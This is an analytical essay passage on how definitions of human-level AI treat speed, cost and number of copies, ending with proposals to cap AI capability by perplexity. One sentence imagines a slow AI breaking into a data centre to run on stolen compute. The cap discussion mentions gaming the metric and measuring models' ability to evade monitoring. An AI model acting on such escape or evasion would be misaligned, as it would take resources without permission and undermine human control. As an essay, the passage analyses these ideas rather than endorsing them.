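The result changes if the expert and the machine have the same deadline. In an hour, the expert does an hour of thinking and the machine does the equivalent of 12 minutes. In a month of 730 hours, the expert works for about 174 hours, while the machine, which never stops, does the equivalent of 146. A model as good as the best people could probably beat most experts with 84 per cent of their thinking time, but not with 20 per cent. On this reading, it would be a one-month AGI but not a one-hour AGI, the reverse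 of today's systems, which do best on short tasks.

METR's time horizon has the same ambiguity. Lifland and Jurkovic removed it in their forecast by counting an AI's success only if it finishes the task at least as quickly and cheaply as a human would. The one-fifth-speed machine has no horizon under this condition because it is slower than a human on every task, whereas its horizon would otherwise be as long as any task METR could devise.

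Ngo also extended his definition to groups of experts. That version specifies how many people the machine has to beat but not how many copies of the machine may take part, and it still doesn't specify the machine's speed or cost.

### Milestones for automating research

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of how AI might come to automate AI research, relied on a milestone that specifies all three. Lifland and Jurkovic define a "superhuman coder" as a system with which an AI company could meet these conditions, using 5 per cent of its compute:

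- It can run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers.
- On average, each agent finishes coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best engineer.

Speed here means how soon the task is done, not how fast the model writes or thinks. Coding tasks include setting up experiments but not deciding which ones to run.

The one-fifth-speed machine is 150 times too slow to qualify, and running extra copies would not make any single task finish sooner. The cost condition is unusual because it depends on the company. A company that doubled its supply of chips could run twice as many agents of the same model on 5 per cent of them, so it might meet the condition when a competitor with fewer chips did not.

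Since the end of 2025 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has used a different milestone, the "automated coder", which is an AI that can do all of a leading company's coding. A slow machine might qualify if the company could run enough copies and wait for them to finish. The description of the one-fifth-speed machine doesn't include those details, so it is unclear whether that machine would qualify.

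Readers of that forecast disagreed about whether speed alone can make an AI superhuman. One argued that an AI which does a month of a person's work in 20 minutes, with 80 per cent reliability, is clearly superhuman already. Another took "superhuman" to mean an AI that can do things people could not do in any amount of time, much as people can do things that field mice never could. A faster chip can produce the first kind of AI but not the second.

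Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, includes speed but not price in his definition of "powerful AI", which Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes. Powerful AI is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work alone for days or weeks. The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, each of which takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, although the physical world or slow software may slow it down.

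The one-fifth-speed machine has the skill, but it is 50 to 500 times too slow to meet the speed condition. At $50 an hour each, a million copies would also cost $438 billion a year. Current language models already write about 20 times as fast as a good typist, so they meet the speed condition, but people disagree about whether their skill is broad and reliable enough.

Redwood Research wanted a version that people could test, so it listed what powerful AI ought to be able to automate. One item is AI research itself, with no human help and at a rate at least comparable to what human labour would achieve. A slow machine could pass this test. Take a company with 4,000 researchers on a 40-hour week and use Davidson and Houlden's λ of 0.6. Each machine does 84 per cent of a full week's thinking, so about 5,350 copies would match the whole staff:

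4,000 × (1 ÷ 0.84)^(1 ÷ 0.6) ≈ 5,350

The copies would cost about $2.3 billion a year, or $586,000 for each researcher they replaced, which a leading AI company might well pay. At λ = 0.3 the company would need about 7,150 copies, at a cost of $3.1 billion. The machine could therefore satisfy the most important part of Redwood's version while being at least 50 times slower than the speed Amodei states.

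The table summarizes the results. Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, in which speed makes up a tenth of the score, would also reject the machine.

| Definition | Speed | Cost | Copies | One-fifth speed, $50 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, at any cost | Any | Any | One is enough | Meets it |
| AI Impacts, at human cost | Enough for the job | No more than a human | Not stated | Fails for most jobs |
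| Expert surveys | Not stated | Less than a human on every task | Not stated | Fails |
| t-AGI | Limits only the human's time | Not stated | Not stated | Open |
| Superhuman coder | Tasks done 30 times faster | 5% of company's compute | 30 per engineer | Fails |
| Automated coder | Not stated | Not stated | Enough to do all the coding | Open |
| Powerful AI (Amodei) | 10 to 100 times human | Not stated | Millions | Fails |
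| Powerful AI (Redwood's research test) | Keeps pace with human staff | Not stated | As many as needed | Could meet it |

### How far the date could move

Suppose the machine still costs $50 per hour of running time, but better chips and programs make it faster. Each improvement then cuts the time and cost of a given amount of thinking by the same factor. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated how long AI would take to go from human cost and speed to 30 times faster and cheaper, based on how quickly AI capabilities have fallen in price. Lifland's median was 6.9 months, with an 80 per cent range of 1 to 48 months. The next table applies the median and the slow end of that range to the one-fifth-speed machine, assuming steady exponential progress.

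| Speed (human = 1) | Cost of an hour's thinking | What the machine now satisfies | Delay, median | Delay, slow end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/5 | $250 | Human-level at any cost | None | None |
| 1 | $50 | Human cost, for a job that pays $50 | 3 months | 1.9 years |
| 5 | $10 | The surveys' cost condition, if nobody works for less than $10 | 7 months | 3.8 years |
| 10 | $5 | Lowest speed for powerful AI | 8 months | 4.6 years |
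| 30 | $1.67 | Speed of a superhuman coder | 10 months | 5.9 years |
| 100 | $0.50 | Highest speed for powerful AI | 13 months | 7.3 years |

The choice of definition could move the date of "human-level AI" by about one year if prices fall quickly and about seven years if they fall slowly, even when everyone agrees on what the machine can do.

The dates spread further apart when the starting cost is higher. For the emulation that costs $40,000 an hour to run in real time, the cost would have to fall 800-fold before an hour of its thinking cost $50. That takes about 14 months at the median rate and nearly eight years at the slow one. But price trends for language models may not apply to the emulation, because it has to store a fixed number of synapses. If present hardware limits such an emulation to about five times human speed, it would never count as powerful AI on that hardware, even if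 it became much less expensive.

Forecasters are much less certain about when a machine will have the skill. Lifland and Jurkovic list the gaps that would remain after AI systems master a set of research tasks called RE-Bench, such as handling large codebases and working without feedback. Lifland's median estimates for these gaps add up to about 42 months at the 2024 rate of progress, and cost and speed account for only 7 of them. His overall 80 per cent range for the superhuman coder ran from 2026 to beyond 2050. Disagreement over definitions adds little error by comparison, but forecasters can remove it by stating their definitions.

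### Which definition fits which question

For replacing workers, human cost is the right standard, as AI Impacts recommends, but wages differ so much between jobs that no single date applies to all of them. At $250 for an hour's thinking, the one-fifth-speed machine would compete first for highly paid work with generous deadlines. It would compete with the person who answers emails only after its price had fallen 25-fold. The survey definition isn't met until machines can replace workers in the last such job, so it gives little indication of when this process starts.

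AI Impacts' advice to use human cost seems too strict for research. A company racing to build better AI may gain far more from a month's lead than it saves on salaries, so it would pay more than human cost for a fast enough system. It needs to know how much faster research would go, which depends on the system's speed, the number of copies and how well the copies work together. The definitions of the superhuman coder and Amodei's powerful AI specify both speed and the number of copies, so they suit this question better than any definition based on wages.

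In an emergency, elapsed time matters much more than price. Suppose hackers are inside a hospital's network and the best human expert would need eight hours to find how they got in. The one-fifth-speed machine would take 40 hours and cost $2,000. It fails the human-cost test because of a price any hospital would gladly pay, but passes the any-cost test even though its answer would probably come too late. A t-AGI definition that gives the human and the machine the same deadline and ignores price would work better here.

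If the question is whether human-level AI is possible at all, the definition can allow any speed and any cost. A single machine that took a year to do a week's work would show that it is possible. The same definition is useful for thinking about dangerous AI, because a slow system may not stay slow. If the machine running at one-fifth of human speed broke into a data centre with five times as many chips, and its program could spread across them, it would run at human speed at someone else's expense.

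### Three numbers or one

The best reason to state speed, cost and copies separately is that machines with the same total can differ greatly in what they achieve. A superhuman coder has 30 times as many agents as the company has engineers, each 30 times as fast, so its throughput is 900 times that of the human team. Other combinations give the same throughput. With λ at 0.6, their output on a shared project would be:

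| Agents per engineer | Speed of each | Throughput (human team = 1) | Output at λ = 0.6 (human team = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 900 | 231 |
| 900 | 1 | 900 | 59 |
| 4,500 | 1/5 | 900 | 31 |

A definition that required only "900 times the throughput of the human engineers" would treat all three as equal, although the fastest does more than seven times as much as the slowest. Price per hour of thinking also hides differences in speed. An hour of human-speed thinking costs $50 on a machine that runs at one-tenth human speed for $5 an hour, and also on one that runs at ten times human speed for $500 an hour, but the first takes ten hours and the second takes six minutes.

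A single number also has advantages. A survey that asks for a date under every combination of speed, price and copies would exhaust its respondents. A definition with several thresholds also requires someone to choose each one, and a system meets the definition only when it passes the last of them. By then the system may be far beyond people in every other respect. AI Impacts similarly argues that a machine at least as skilled as a human at everything will be much better at many things, so the first "human-level" machine is likely to be superhuman in practice.

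An AI's performance could be summarized in a single number by what buyers will pay for it, since customers already weigh speed against quality and price. AI Impacts gives two examples of why this is difficult. If AI replaced every hairdresser by offering slightly worse but much cheaper haircuts, it is unclear whether it would have matched human hairdressers. Companies also pay more for some microscopes than for a person, but that doesn't make a microscope human-level. The lowest cost of finishing a particular job by its deadline is a more promising measure, because the owner can choose whatever mix of speed and number of copies achieves it. But this cost differs from job to job, so a fair summary would still need several figures.

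### The proposal to limit AI by perplexity

Whether to use one number or several became a practical question in late 2026, when AI companies began to discuss limits on how capable their systems may become. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, went further in *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people".

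Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman's plan rests on two principles. The limits can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a company should have to show that it has enough safeguards before it passes each limit. Altman and Brockman favour perplexity as the measure and call it OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ". They don't say where the first limit should be or who would enforce it.

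A language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. To find its perplexity, researchers run it on text it has not seen and check what probability it gave to each token that actually followed:

log-perplexity = average of −log(probability given to the actual next token)

Lower scores are better. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a score of 0.69 means that the model typically gives the right token a probability of 50 per cent. According to *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 (37 per cent) and GPT-4 about 0.91 (40 per cent). A model at about 0.76 (47 per cent) began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

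That range may be close. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's score fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. Getting from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the old rate but five months at the new one.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he considers perplexity an excellent research tool and wants to work on shared measures, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

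Perplexity covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which the model practises tasks and gets feedback. In Kaplan's figures, which appear in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 on a combined measure of capability, while o3 scored 149. A limit on perplexity would have stopped the weaker model first. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity scores in OpenAI's own record, although almost three years of progress separated them.

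Kaplan's second drawback is that companies could easily make a model's perplexity look worse without making the model weaker. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example. A model that never produces the letter Z assigns that letter zero probability, so the model's perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. They expect auditors to notice anything so obvious, and they worry more about subtler tricks.

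The third is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to make models behave in unintended ways. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, cites a further point from Anthropic's reply, that companies could also spend the waiting time finding better ways to train. Larsen and colleagues think current pretrained models may already be good enough to become a "superhuman AI researcher" (another of the AI Futures Project's milestones) with further training, and that this researcher could then build smarter systems despite the limit. They still support the proposal because they expect it to slow progress and give regulators something to improve on.

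Perplexity doesn't measure how fast a model runs or how many copies of it are running. The score depends only on the probabilities the model assigns to a fixed text. Moving GPT-6 Astra to chips that run it eight times faster would leave its perplexity unchanged, and so would setting 10,000 agents to work on one problem. According to Pachocki's post, a model's written reasoning doesn't reduce its perplexity, so extra thinking time makes no difference either.

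This is a serious gap in a plan to limit AI relative to people, because a company whose model sat exactly at the limit could make it ten times faster, or run ten times as many copies, without breaking any rule. It would have good reason to, since better algorithms usually let a smaller model reach the same perplexity, and a smaller model is faster and cheaper to run. Larsen and colleagues worry that under a limit such advances would accumulate unused until somebody broke or relaxed the rules, but companies would probably use some of them to make models faster and run more copies.

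The scale also has no point that represents human ability. People don't assign probabilities to tokens, and a superb surgeon or physicist may be unable to guess the next symbol in OpenAI's code, the text the company uses for its test. The one-fifth-speed machine might therefore score badly, and speeding it up a thousandfold would not change its score.

Pachocki proposed basing limits on perplexity "and other measurements". Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Measuring that speedup would capture both speed and copies, because a faster model or a larger number of useful agents should make research go faster. It would also weight speed and copies by what they achieve, so nobody would have to know λ in advance. But the measure describes a company rather than a model, since the same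 model could produce a large speedup at a company with millions of chips and almost none at one that can afford only a few copies.
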